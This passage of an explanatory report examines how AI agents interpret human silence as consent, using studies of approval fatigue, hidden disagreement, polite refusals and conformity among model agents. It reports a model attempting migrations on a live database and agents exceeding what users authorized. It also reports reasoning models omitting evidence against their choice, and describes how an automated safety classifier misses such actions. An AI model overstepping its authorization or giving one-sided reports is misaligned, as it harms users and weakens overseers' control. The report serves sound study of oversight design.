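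OpenAI has since worked on a design that reduces the agent's need to choose between waiting and guessing. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes test versions from early September in which the agent asks a question and continues with other work while the question stays open. Users can leave several questions pending, return to a half-written answer, or skip a question. A new question shows a countdown, which disappears as soon as the user opens the question or starts to type, so users don't lose the chance to reply while they are thinking.

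This works well if the agent has something else to do. The database agent could copy data to the new server while it waits to hear about the billing job. If all the remaining work depends on the answer, the agent has to stop or proceed on a guess. The longer it proceeds, the more work it will have to redo if the guess turns out to be wrong.

OpenAI's developers also corrected how the model behaves in sessions that can't display questions, such as automated tests. Its instructions now depend on whether the question tool is available. Without this correction, the model could have asked a question that nobody would see, then waited for a reply or acted on the lack of one.

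### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts may not avoid the problem of silence, even though they require a stated yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions in a row.

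The 97% approval rate isn't enough to establish this by itself, because most commands that coding agents want to run are harmless. OpenAI published an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, 720 of which would have interrupted a user for approval. An automated reviewer rejected 7 of those 720, or about 1%. If the true share of bad requests is close to that, a perfectly attentive person would approve more than 97%. The count depends heavily on the kind of work, and the reviewer could have missed some bad actions.

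Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Some of this difference must come from what people are judging. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Plans also come up far less often than permission prompts, and their consequences are easier to understand than those of a single command. The figures at least show that people who approve nearly every permission prompt will readily reject a plan.

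By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Clicking "don't ask again" turns one approval into permission for everything similar that follows, so the agent is soon acting on the user's silence again.

Anthropic then directly tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 937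 of the same commands, or 89%.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

By these numbers, an express approval can be weaker evidence of safety than a missing objection. Suppose 10% of proposed commands are dangerous and nobody blocks a safe one. Approval from a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 8.8%, and approval from a person who catches 5% lowers it only to 9.5%. Silence from the engineer in the earlier example, who reports 30% of flaws, lowers it to 7.2%. Olson and Sarter's pilots, who had to consent to the automation's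 actions and still missed its errors, are an older example of how weak approval can be as evidence.

The people blocked only 6 commands that the automated check had let through, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% may not be the rate for working programmers. The testers had none of their own code at risk and no reason to care whether the test environment survived, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most subscribers. The 89% means little without a count of false alarms, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported that the check had stopped something in about 10% of its sessions,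 but that figure doesn't separate correct stops from mistaken ones.

Records from ordinary use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

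The automated check targets actions that are destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. A routine database migration may be none of these, and the check would have no more information about the billing job than the agent has. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the testers' results, such a review is much more useful when it comes once, with a full plan, than after dozens of other prompts. HiveMQ similarly warns that constant requests reduce the attention each one receives, and suggests that agents ask only when their confidence is low or the effects are wide.

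Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI breaks these figures down by country or by the user's rank at work, so readers can't tell from them whether junior engineers approve more than managers do, or whether people in places with high power distance block fewer commands. The person who answers a prompt in Claude Code is usually the person who gave the agent its task, so the data contain little evidence about what people do when their manager gave the agent the task.

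### Detecting dissatisfaction in the next message

Users who don't object often keep typing, and their next message might show what they thought. In about a fifth of the conversations where Shao and colleagues found some friction, the user didn't try to fix the problem.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested whether software can detect dissatisfaction in such messages. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. This is better than asking outsiders, who often misread how a writer feels. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after a marked response.

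The researchers scored each method by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying response, averaged over strict and lenient settings of the detector. Flagging messages at random would score 17.8%. The best methods, including a small language model that the researchers had trained on part of the data, scored about 33%. GPT-5.1, which they simply asked to classify the messages, scored about 26%.

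Some dissatisfaction showed only in a change in how the user wrote. One method looks for messages that are unusual compared with the rest. It scored 20.0%, barely above chance, with only the user's latest message, and 32.8% with the previous one as well. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, got a flowery paragraph, and replied "SHORTER". Alone, that word might be an ordinary request, but it suggests impatience from a user who wrote the first request as a full sentence.

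Users can also change the subject suddenly without being annoyed. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged a user who had pasted in a line of code that didn't follow from ChatGPT's last reply, probably because it treated the change of subject as a sign of annoyance.

A detector performing at this level could help an agent decide when to check in. Suppose a follow-up question does 5 units of harm and leaving a dissatisfied user alone does 20. Asking is then worthwhile when the chance of dissatisfaction is above 25%. The base rate is 17.8%, so the agent should not ask after every message, but it should ask after a flag that is right a third of the time. Stopping work at every flag would be excessive, because two out of three would be false alarms.

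The scores could be somewhat too high, because messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data, and a trained model might have learned a particular user's style. Dissatisfaction with an answer also differs from disagreement with a plan, and these users were alone with ChatGPT. Most importantly, the method needs a next message, so it can't be applied to the engineer in the migration channel, who hasn't written one.

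## Tests of whether language models notice unspoken disagreement

If an engineer hasn't replied, a language model could still read what the team has said, guess where people may have understood it differently, and ask them. Researchers have tried this in simulated conversations and a few real meetings. They have also tested whether models recognize a polite refusal, and whether models speak up when they disagree with one another.

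### Questions that expose a misunderstanding

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, studied conversations that end in agreement although the participants have different things in mind. In their example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some software, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version that uses the programming language Lua, but the engineer prepares for its modern successor, PyTorch. The transcript contains no hesitation for a model to detect. Asking whether anyone disagrees wouldn't help either, because neither person is aware of the misunderstanding.

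Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript and writes a few multiple-choice questions about points that people may have understood differently.
2. Each participant answers alone, without seeing the other answers.
3. If two people choose different options, the question has found a possible disagreement.
4. The participants check whether the difference is real and whether they had already discussed it.

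Two people's answers show whether they disagree, so the model doesn't have to judge that itself. In the migration channel, an agent might ask whether it is about to move the live database or the test copy. An engineer who mistakenly thought it was the test copy would say so, revealing the mistake before 5 p.m.

To score models, Liu and colleagues needed conversations with known hidden disagreements. They had GPT-5.4 invent pairs of characters with private goals and unstated assumptions, plant several disagreements between them, and write a dialogue in which neither character raises the disagreements. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions as each character. GPT-5.4 judged whether each difference between the characters' answers was meaningful and matched a planted disagreement.

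The F1 score combines precision, the share of a model's questions that expose a planted disagreement, and recall, the share of planted disagreements that those questions expose.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one test conversation, a product manager called Nina and a data scientist called Leo discuss software that flags possible insider trading. They agree to "refresh the graph", but Nina means running the existing process again on recent data, while Leo means changing how the software builds the graph. The conversation contains four planted, unspoken disagreements of this kind. A model that Liu and colleagues had trained for the task asked five questions. Four each exposed a different disagreement, and the fifth repeated one of them. The model's precision was 80% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 89%. GPT-5.4 scored zero on the same conversation, mostly because Nina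 and Leo gave identical answers to its questions. It found one real disagreement that had not been planted, but the scoring counts only planted ones.

The table gives averages over 300 test conversations. F1 is also averaged over conversations, so it differs slightly from the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Model | Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | List the disagreements | 29.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% |
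| GPT-5.4 | Write questions | 44.7% | 57.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | List the disagreements | 23.3% | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Write questions | 37.5% | 23.3% | 28.0% |
| IoA-Prober-8B | Write questions | 50.5% | 53.9% | 51.8% |

All nine models tested on both tasks did better with questions, by 13.5 points on average. IoA-Prober-8B is Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, further trained with rewards for question sets with a high F1. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is not statistically significant. Its score may also be slightly inflated, because its training conversations came from the same generator as the test conversations, with the same model playing the characters.

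When the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the characters' private goals and assumptions, its F1 rose from 49.5% to 82.0%. Qwen3-8B rose from 28.0% to 75.8%, well above GPT-5.4's score without that information. So the models mostly lacked knowledge of what each person was taking for granted. The database agent has the same problem, since nothing in the channel mentions the billing job. It might still ask which jobs write to the old server. But Liu and colleagues' method offers people two to four interpretations to choose from, so a concern the model didn't anticipate may not be among them.

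They then tried the method with 43 participants in 18 real working meetings, which lasted 35 minutes on average and were mostly about research or software. IoA-Prober-8B found 2.89 confirmed hidden disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. A disagreement counted as confirmed if at least one participant accepted it as real and previously unspoken. The paper's percentages imply that 55 of the trained model's questions split the participants. At least one person confirmed 52 of these, a majority confirmed 34, and everyone in the meeting confirmed 22, or 1.22 per meeting. The study did not check whether any of the disagreements later caused trouble.

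The questions also take people's time. The trained model wrote an average of 4.5 per conversation in the simulated test. At that rate, ten people in the migration channel would have to give about 45 answers for each plan, which is hard to justify for a routine change.

The study concerns misunderstandings that nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues reason that if people were aware of a disagreement, it would already be explicit. But in many workplaces people knowingly keep disagreements to themselves, as Milliken's interviews with employees showed. Asking people separately might reveal these disagreements too, but the study doesn't establish how often. The simulated characters were told to answer from their own point of view and had no reason to fear anyone. The people in the real meetings already worked together on the task, and the researchers didn't compare junior and senior participants.

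Safeguards that suit a misunderstanding could deter a frightened employee. Liu and colleagues advise showing everyone the questions and the combined results, so that an organizer can't use the tool to spy on others. In a small team, the combined results could reveal that one person had contradicted the manager.

### Polite refusals in Persian and Hindi

Sometimes a person does reply, but the words don't mean what they seem to. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on taarof, the Persian courtesy in which an offer or a refusal may be only ritual. The benchmark has 450 role-play scenarios reviewed by native speakers. In one, a boss in an Iranian office offers an employee coffee, and the model, playing the employee, should decline at first. Taarof would be out of place in about 30% of the scenarios, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything.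 GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected behavior and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 50.

None of the five models got more than 42% right where the situation called for taarof. Native speakers scored 81.8% and people with no Iranian background 42.3%, with eleven people in each group. The models scored between 76% and 93% where directness was appropriate.

General politeness was a poor predictor of these results. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3 8B's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations in the scenarios that called for taarof. For example, a passenger who warmly thanks a taxi driver for a free ride is being polite, but is also accepting an offer the driver probably didn't mean.

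The models' low scores don't seem to reflect a fixed limit. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Training Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad replies raised it from 37.2% to 79.5% on scenarios it hadn't seen, close to the native speakers' score. The benchmark is also partly a test of manners, since only about a quarter of the scenarios directly test whether a model recognizes somebody else's taarof, and the others ask it to start the ritual or keep it going.

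Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for missed objections in *VakyArth*. They wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam and gave them to five models with between 8 and 111 billion parameters. In one Hindi item, a woman answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try"). Native speakers recognize this as a polite no, but models predicted that she would come. An agent that made the same mistake in the migration channel could log an engineer's refusal as support.

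The models also mistook acceptance for refusal. In one example, a young relative at a Malayalam wedding takes a gift of cash while saying it wasn't necessary, and the models read this as a genuine rejection. So a rule that treated every hedge as a refusal would also fail.

Singh and colleagues found that every model did better in every language when choosing among four interpretations than when judging whether a conclusion followed from what someone had said. An agent reading a chat channel doesn't get a list of interpretations, so multiple-choice scores may overstate how well it would do. The items came from one native speaker per language, and they are better evidence of what kinds of errors models make than of how often models would make them with real colleagues.

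Scores of this kind can also be misleading. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, examined indirect refusals in Japanese with TinySwallow, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity identified which situations called for an indirect refusal with 95% accuracy, which seemed to show that the model understood them. But when Braun changed the situation, the reply to which the model assigned a higher probability changed in only 43% of the 56 items. The polite and blunt replies also differed in length, and Braun concluded that the 95% was an artifact of how the test items were written.

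Results in Chinese vary widely. In *The Mask of Civility* (2026), the best models scored 0.86 out of 1 at telling sincere politeness from mock politeness and rudeness without seeing any examples. But in *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), which used indirect and playful comments from social media, models were right 68.7% of the time and people 90.8%. A team that wants to know whether its assistant can recognize a soft refusal would have to test it on the kinds of refusals the team's members use.

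Models can also be indirect when they disagree. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how they respond to factual errors in several languages. When users asked for information, models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the pushback was only indirect. A model reviewing a migration plan in one of these languages might object to a flaw so gently that the planning agent, or a hurried manager, carries on.

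### Models that agree without discussion

Some systems have several copies of a model discuss a problem in the hope that they will catch one another's mistakes. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines two such systems for medical questions, MedAgents and MDAgents. The paper uses the term "silent agreement" for cases where the agents settle on an answer without meaningful discussion, criticism or checking. The table shows how common this was on two sets of hard questions.

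| System and questions | Silent agreement, all questions | Silent agreement, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgents, MedQA | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| MedAgents, PubMedQA | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| MDAgents, MedQA | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| MDAgents, PubMedQA | 61.0% | 64.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that silent agreement is a dominant type of failure. The right-hand column shows that it was common when the agents answered wrongly, but it was almost as common across all the questions. By Bayes' rule, learning that the agents agreed in silence multiplies the chance of a wrong answer by between 0.97 and 1.12. The paper reports a statistically significant association between silence and errors, but these figures suggest that it is small. Someone who relies on such a system could infer almost nothing from silence, because the agents raised no objection about as often when they were wrong as when they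 were right.

The researchers then added a "catfish agent", a model designed to challenge the others, and to do so more forcefully when they agree quickly. Silent agreement fell to 17% on MedQA and 11% on PubMedQA. Across nine sets of medical questions, the new system averaged about 45% correct, compared with 28% for o3-mini, the model it ran on, answering alone. The system also added a moderator, several experts and repeated rounds of discussion, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the dissent.

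A silent agent may have nothing to add, or it may be withholding a different answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, tried to distinguish these cases by asking each agent twice in every round, once for an answer to share with the group and once in a separate query that told the agent nobody would see its reply. Their main task was a hidden profile, in which each member of a group holds different clues and only the combined clues point to the right answer. The migration has the same structure, because the engineer holds the one fact that changes the decision.

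Three rates describe a group. The withholding rate, c, is the chance that an agent states the majority's answer when its private answer differs from the majority it sees. This is roughly one minus the speak-up rate. The internalization rate, a, is the chance that an agent that has gone along with the majority also gives the majority's answer in private. The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often visible dissent moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

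Suppose nearly everyone starts with the wrong answer. In each round, the small group of agents with the right answer changes in size by a factor of about

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The first subtraction is the loss from agents who go along and come to share the majority's view. The addition is the gain from dissent that someone voices. The correct minority grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when c is below a critical value:

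c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical withholding rate is about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, a correct minority of 10% grows to about 12.7% after one round. If they withhold 80% of the time, the minority shrinks to about 7.2%, so discussion makes the group less accurate.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. Agents withheld less when told to be honest and more when told to value cohesion. The further a group was above its critical value, the less discussion improved on a vote taken beforehand. The same pattern appeared on two of three outside benchmarks and was unclear on the third. Agents withheld least on the benchmark where a single clue could rule out an option, and most where the clues were weak. Employees who believe they need solid data before raising a problem behave similarly, though a model may just be giving a weak clue little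 weight.

"Withholding" is a misleading name for part of what the study measured. If an agent states the majority's answer and also gives it in private, the study counts that as both withholding and internalization, but the agent may no longer disagree. A follow-up experiment suggests that this is common. When the researchers made agents always state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion nearly vanished. Only GPT-4o mini improved when agents had to state their own answer. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had no hidden disagreement to reveal.

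A private channel therefore helps a team of models if an agent is withholding a different answer, but not if the agent has already adopted the majority's. Switching off step-by-step reasoning made agents less likely to adopt the majority's answer and increased the gain from discussion. The reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own choice and leave out evidence against it. So a reviewing agent could report that it agrees with the migration plan, give the same answer in private, and never mention a file that refers to the billing job.

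Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that the private answers are what a model really believes. In each round, their agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue, which leaves less room for persuasion than an ordinary discussion.

### Pluralistic ignorance among models

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phantom-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether language models show pluralistic ignorance, in which people who privately disagree each think the others agree. In each of its 480 scenarios, four copies of a model must choose whether to proceed, block, or send a case for review. In one, a bank client wants to move $5 million through newly created anonymous wallets and explains the route only vaguely. The right decision is to send the case for review.

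Each agent first decides alone. It then sees comments from supposed colleagues that hint at proceeding, which is the wrong decision here, without mentioning a vote or a majority. The agent gives a public decision and estimates what the group privately thinks. In another condition, the researchers also show it what the other three agents had decided alone. The table gives the share of correct decisions for five of the nine models.

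| Model | Alone | After ambiguous comments | After seeing the others' private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 78.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |

Every model did worse after the comments, and Qwen 2.5 7B fell the most, by 47.8 points. In 47.3% of the scenarios, at least three of Qwen's four copies were right alone and at most one was right in public, compared with 15.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neutral comments lowered most models' scores far less, so having more text to read doesn't explain the fall.

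It is less clear that mistaken beliefs about the group caused the agents to change their decisions. Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged what most of the other agents privately thought 77.1% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B only 55.6% of the time, yet Qwen changed its decisions much more. Gemini often seems to have concluded that the others disagreed with it but kept its own answer. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their averages whether a false belief caused any particular decision. The comments might also have persuaded some agents on the merits.

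The recovery in the last column is similarly ambiguous. Most of the private decisions were right, so an agent could recover just by copying them, without revising any belief about its colleagues. All four agents were also copies of one model, so showing an agent what the other three had decided alone was probably close to reminding it of its own first answer. Llama 3.1 8B got worse after the disclosure, and the results don't explain why.

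Copies of one model also tend to converge on the same mistakes. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discuss investments. When the randomness of their answers was set low, a modest initial preference for American stocks became a shared bias within one or two rounds. In controlled tests, mixing different agents weakened the effect. A planning agent that gets no objection from ten copies of itself should count them as roughly one reviewer.

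Specific questions seem to help models as well as people. When Liu and colleagues tried their method on teams of GPT-5.4 agents, the share of hidden-profile problems solved rose from 66.2% to 73.8%, or five more problems out of 65. The share was 65.4% when the agents were asked to search their own discussion for hidden disagreements. Given that same general request, teams of the smaller Qwen3-8B took more than seven extra rounds of discussion per problem and solved only one more problem.

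### From test models to assistants in real teams

Many of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The taarof study used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its scores are weak evidence of what a current assistant would do, especially since changing the language nearly doubled one score. In Phantom-Bench, a small model from 2024 dropped 47.8 points, which would be a bad estimate for a leading commercial assistant. The three Gemini models dropped between 13 and 16 points.

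Newer or larger models are not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost more accuracy after the comments than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and Llama 3.1 8B lost less than Qwen 2.5 32B, which is four times its size. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, which ran in August and September 2026, reasoning made agents more likely to adopt a majority's answer. A company would have to test its own assistant with the instructions it gives that assistant.

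The simulated participants are a more serious limitation than the age of the models. Someone wrote each simulated character's private assumptions into its instructions, and the character reveals them when asked. A real engineer who said nothing in the channel may, for the same reasons, give the manager's answer to a multiple-choice question. The 18 real meetings are therefore the best evidence about human teams. They support using a model to find misunderstandings among English-speaking colleagues who cooperate willingly, but are weak evidence about people who are afraid to object.

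Stronger models should also fit the finding that models lack private context, because reasoning can't reliably recover a fact that nobody has written down. But an assistant in a company can often see more than a transcript. The database agent could check the old server's logs, see that a billing job writes to it every evening, and correct the plan without anyone having to contradict the manager. The logs wouldn't help with an objection that exists only in somebody's head, such as a doubt about whether customers will accept an hour of downtime.

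None of these studies tested whether a model can tell that a junior colleague privately disagrees with a plan the boss has praised. Researchers could have a current assistant read a real team's messages, predict who disagrees with each plan, and compare the predictions with what people tell an outsider in confidence. Until someone does this, an assistant's statement that the team seems to agree deserves little more weight than the team's silence.

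## Rules an AI system could follow when nobody objects

Nobody has shown that a language model can detect private disagreement in a real team, so a company that deploys the database agent has to decide what the agent should do when nobody objects. The table applies four possible rules to the migration at 5 p.m., when the manager has said "looks good" and the engineer has said nothing. A company can also combine the rules.

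| Rule | What the agent does at 5 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Act only on express approval | Starts if the manager is the required approver, and otherwise waits |
| Treat silence as permission for reversible work | Copies the data but leaves customers on the old server |
| Adjust for culture or rank | Gives the junior engineer's silence little weight, and probably asks |
| Change the question | Has already asked named people which jobs use the old server |

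### Act only on express approval

A strict approval rule leaves an agent little room to assume consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a rule in the product's automated check. Whatever the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate versions of a project's code) doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them. The check treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic has reason to be strict, since its log of internal incidents includes a case in which an overeager model attempted migrations on a live database.

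The rule also covers unclear answers. In Anthropic's sample code for developers, the program prompts the person for a "y" or an "n" and treats anything except "y" as a denial. It can wait indefinitely, or save the session, shut down and resume when the person replies.

The usual complaint about waiting for explicit approval is that work stalls. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists approval requests without a timeout among common mistakes, because an absent reviewer can block an agent forever. Asking more often also causes approval fatigue. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything.

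Both problems have partial remedies. AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. If the default for a migration is to leave customers where they are, neither option treats silence as permission. A company can also require approval only for the few steps that matter. For example, if waiting loses 2 units, a flawed migration loses 100, and 10% of plans are flawed, the approver must catch at least 20% of flawed plans to make up for the wait. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, would fall short of that.

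An uninformed "looks good" could still satisfy this rule, so the request has to inform the approver. AWS wants each request to include the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. If the agent had been required to list every job that writes to the old server, it would have either found the billing job or had to admit that it hadn't looked.

### Treat silence as permission for reversible work

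People who hand over a task usually expect the agent to proceed with it. Under this rule, the agent's authority comes mainly from the original request. The notice gives people a chance to stop a particular step, and their silence means only that nobody has withdrawn that authority, not that everyone agrees.

AWS sorts actions in a similar way. Low-risk, reversible actions run without notice, medium-risk ones go ahead while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible ones need approval. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should likewise prefer actions it can easily reverse by itself. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead so the user can recover them.

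The weakness is that somebody has to judge whether a step is reversible and falls within the request, and an agent trying to finish the job is a poor judge of both. Even a separate check makes mistakes. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something that resembled consent as approval. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning the command that would overwrite the project's history.

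It helps to keep an agent's arguments away from whatever judges its actions. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's prose, so the agent can't persuade it that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier. A team can also list the reversible steps before any particular migration comes up.

Reversibility also depends on someone noticing the damage in time. Suppose a flawed migration loses 100 units if nobody reverses it and 20 if somebody does, and that the chance of a flaw after the engineer's silence is 7.2%, as before. If someone always notices in time, going ahead has an expected loss of 1.4 units. If someone notices half the time, the expected loss rises to 4.3, and if only a quarter of the time, to 5.8. Asking a question that would reveal the flaw loses 5, so the agent should ask only in the last case. An engineer who was reluctant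 to mention the billing job before the migration may be even more reluctant afterwards, when the manager's mistake has lost payments.

In the migration, the rule lets the agent copy the data at 5 p.m. It doesn't cover the switch, which could lose payments, or wiping the old server. Keeping that server for a month would make more of the plan reversible.

Silence can also end an AI system's permission to act once a timer runs out. The October 2025 Model Spec requires every grant of autonomy to include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

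### Adjust for culture or rank

An agent that interprets everyone's silence the same way is not neutral, because it in effect expects everyone to object as readily as outspoken people do. As a result, it overrides quieter colleagues more often. A considerate manager who knew that someone rarely contradicts superiors would not assume that person's silence meant agreement, and it seems odd to require software to ignore the same information.

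Using nationality to interpret silence is stereotyping, and a national average is a poor guide to one person. It would also help the agent very little. Suppose engineers in one country catch and report 25% of flaws and engineers in another 35%. After one engineer's silence, the chance of a flaw is 7.7% in the first country and 6.7% in the second. In the earlier example, asking was worthwhile when this chance was above 5%, so the agent should ask in both countries.

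The engineer could lose much more, because someone from a supposedly quiet country would get extra private questions and might have to confirm a simple "yes" two or three times. If the agent discounts the "yes" as well as the silence, a rule meant to protect quiet people leaves the engineer unable to give approval that counts.

An agent could learn each person's habits by starting from the team's average and adjusting it as evidence about that person comes in. Suppose one plan in ten is flawed, the team reports 30% of flaws, and the agent gives this average the weight of ten flawed plans. If an engineer then reports four of the next five flawed plans, the agent's estimate of that engineer's reporting rate rises to 47%, and the chance that a plan is flawed when the engineer stays silent falls from 7.2% to 5.6%. At one plan a week, the agent would need about a year to see five flawed plans,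 and even then it should still ask the engineer.

Learned profiles need limits too. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the Model Spec edition OpenAI published in October 2026, models should separate what a user said from their own inferences. A preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority, and a one-off request shouldn't become a permanent preference. An agent following these principles could remember that the engineer "asked about the billing job", but it should label "tends to hint" as a guess and not let that guess outweigh a plain "go ahead".

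The EU AI Act is another reason for caution. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, so the agent could fall into that category if its speak-up scores were used in performance reviews. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from people's faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An agent that checked video calls for signs of fear in engineers would risk breaking that ban.

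Rank is a more defensible reason than nationality to doubt that an engineer's silence means consent, because the manager who endorsed the decision can affect the engineer's career, and everyone in the channel knows it. The agent can act on this without guessing why a particular engineer is silent. It can treat any silence after a superior's public endorsement as weak evidence of consent, and privately ask everyone affected the same question.

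### Change the question

Before the manager sees the plan, the agent could privately ask the owner of each connected system which of that system's jobs write to the old server after 5 p.m. If the engineer replied "billing, every evening", the agent would not have to guess what the engineer's silence meant.

Naming the person who must answer is probably the easiest improvement. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another participant seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. A chat channel is very different from an emergency, but Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam found the same effect with email in *Private E-mail Requests and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2002). People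 who were the only recipient of a simple request were more likely to reply, and to reply helpfully, than people who could see that it had gone to others too.

The order of speaking matters even among equals. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt paid participants to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, then announced a guess in turn. In 41 of the 56 rounds where earlier guesses could outweigh a participant's own ball, later participants followed those guesses. They had no boss to fear and were sensibly learning from one another, but the group never learned what they had seen. An engineer who is unsure about the billing job might similarly conclude from "looks good" that the manager has already dealt with it.

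Directive leaders can make this worse. *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model* (Leana, 1985) found that, among 52 four-person student groups, those with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives than those whose leaders encouraged everyone to take part. The leaders differed in their whole manner, so the study can't isolate the effect of who spoke first. Still, together with the urn experiment, it is a good reason to collect juniors' answers before the manager comments.

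Anonymity brings out criticism, but it doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Social Processes and Group Decision Making* (2000), Tom Postmes and Martin Lea combined 12 studies of computer-supported groups and found that the only reliable effect of anonymity was that people contributed more, especially more criticism. People may not enjoy the added criticism. In a 1990 experiment by Terry Connolly and colleagues, anonymous groups with a critical member produced the most ideas. Groups that worked under their own names with a supportive member were the most satisfied but produced the fewest ideas.

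Asking what could go wrong makes criticism part of the task. In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic and found that a premortem reduced confidence in it more than other methods did, including listing pros and cons. But people can lose confidence in a plan without finding a real flaw in it. The engineer would probably name the billing job in a premortem, but someone who had never heard of it could not.

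### Real and assigned dissent

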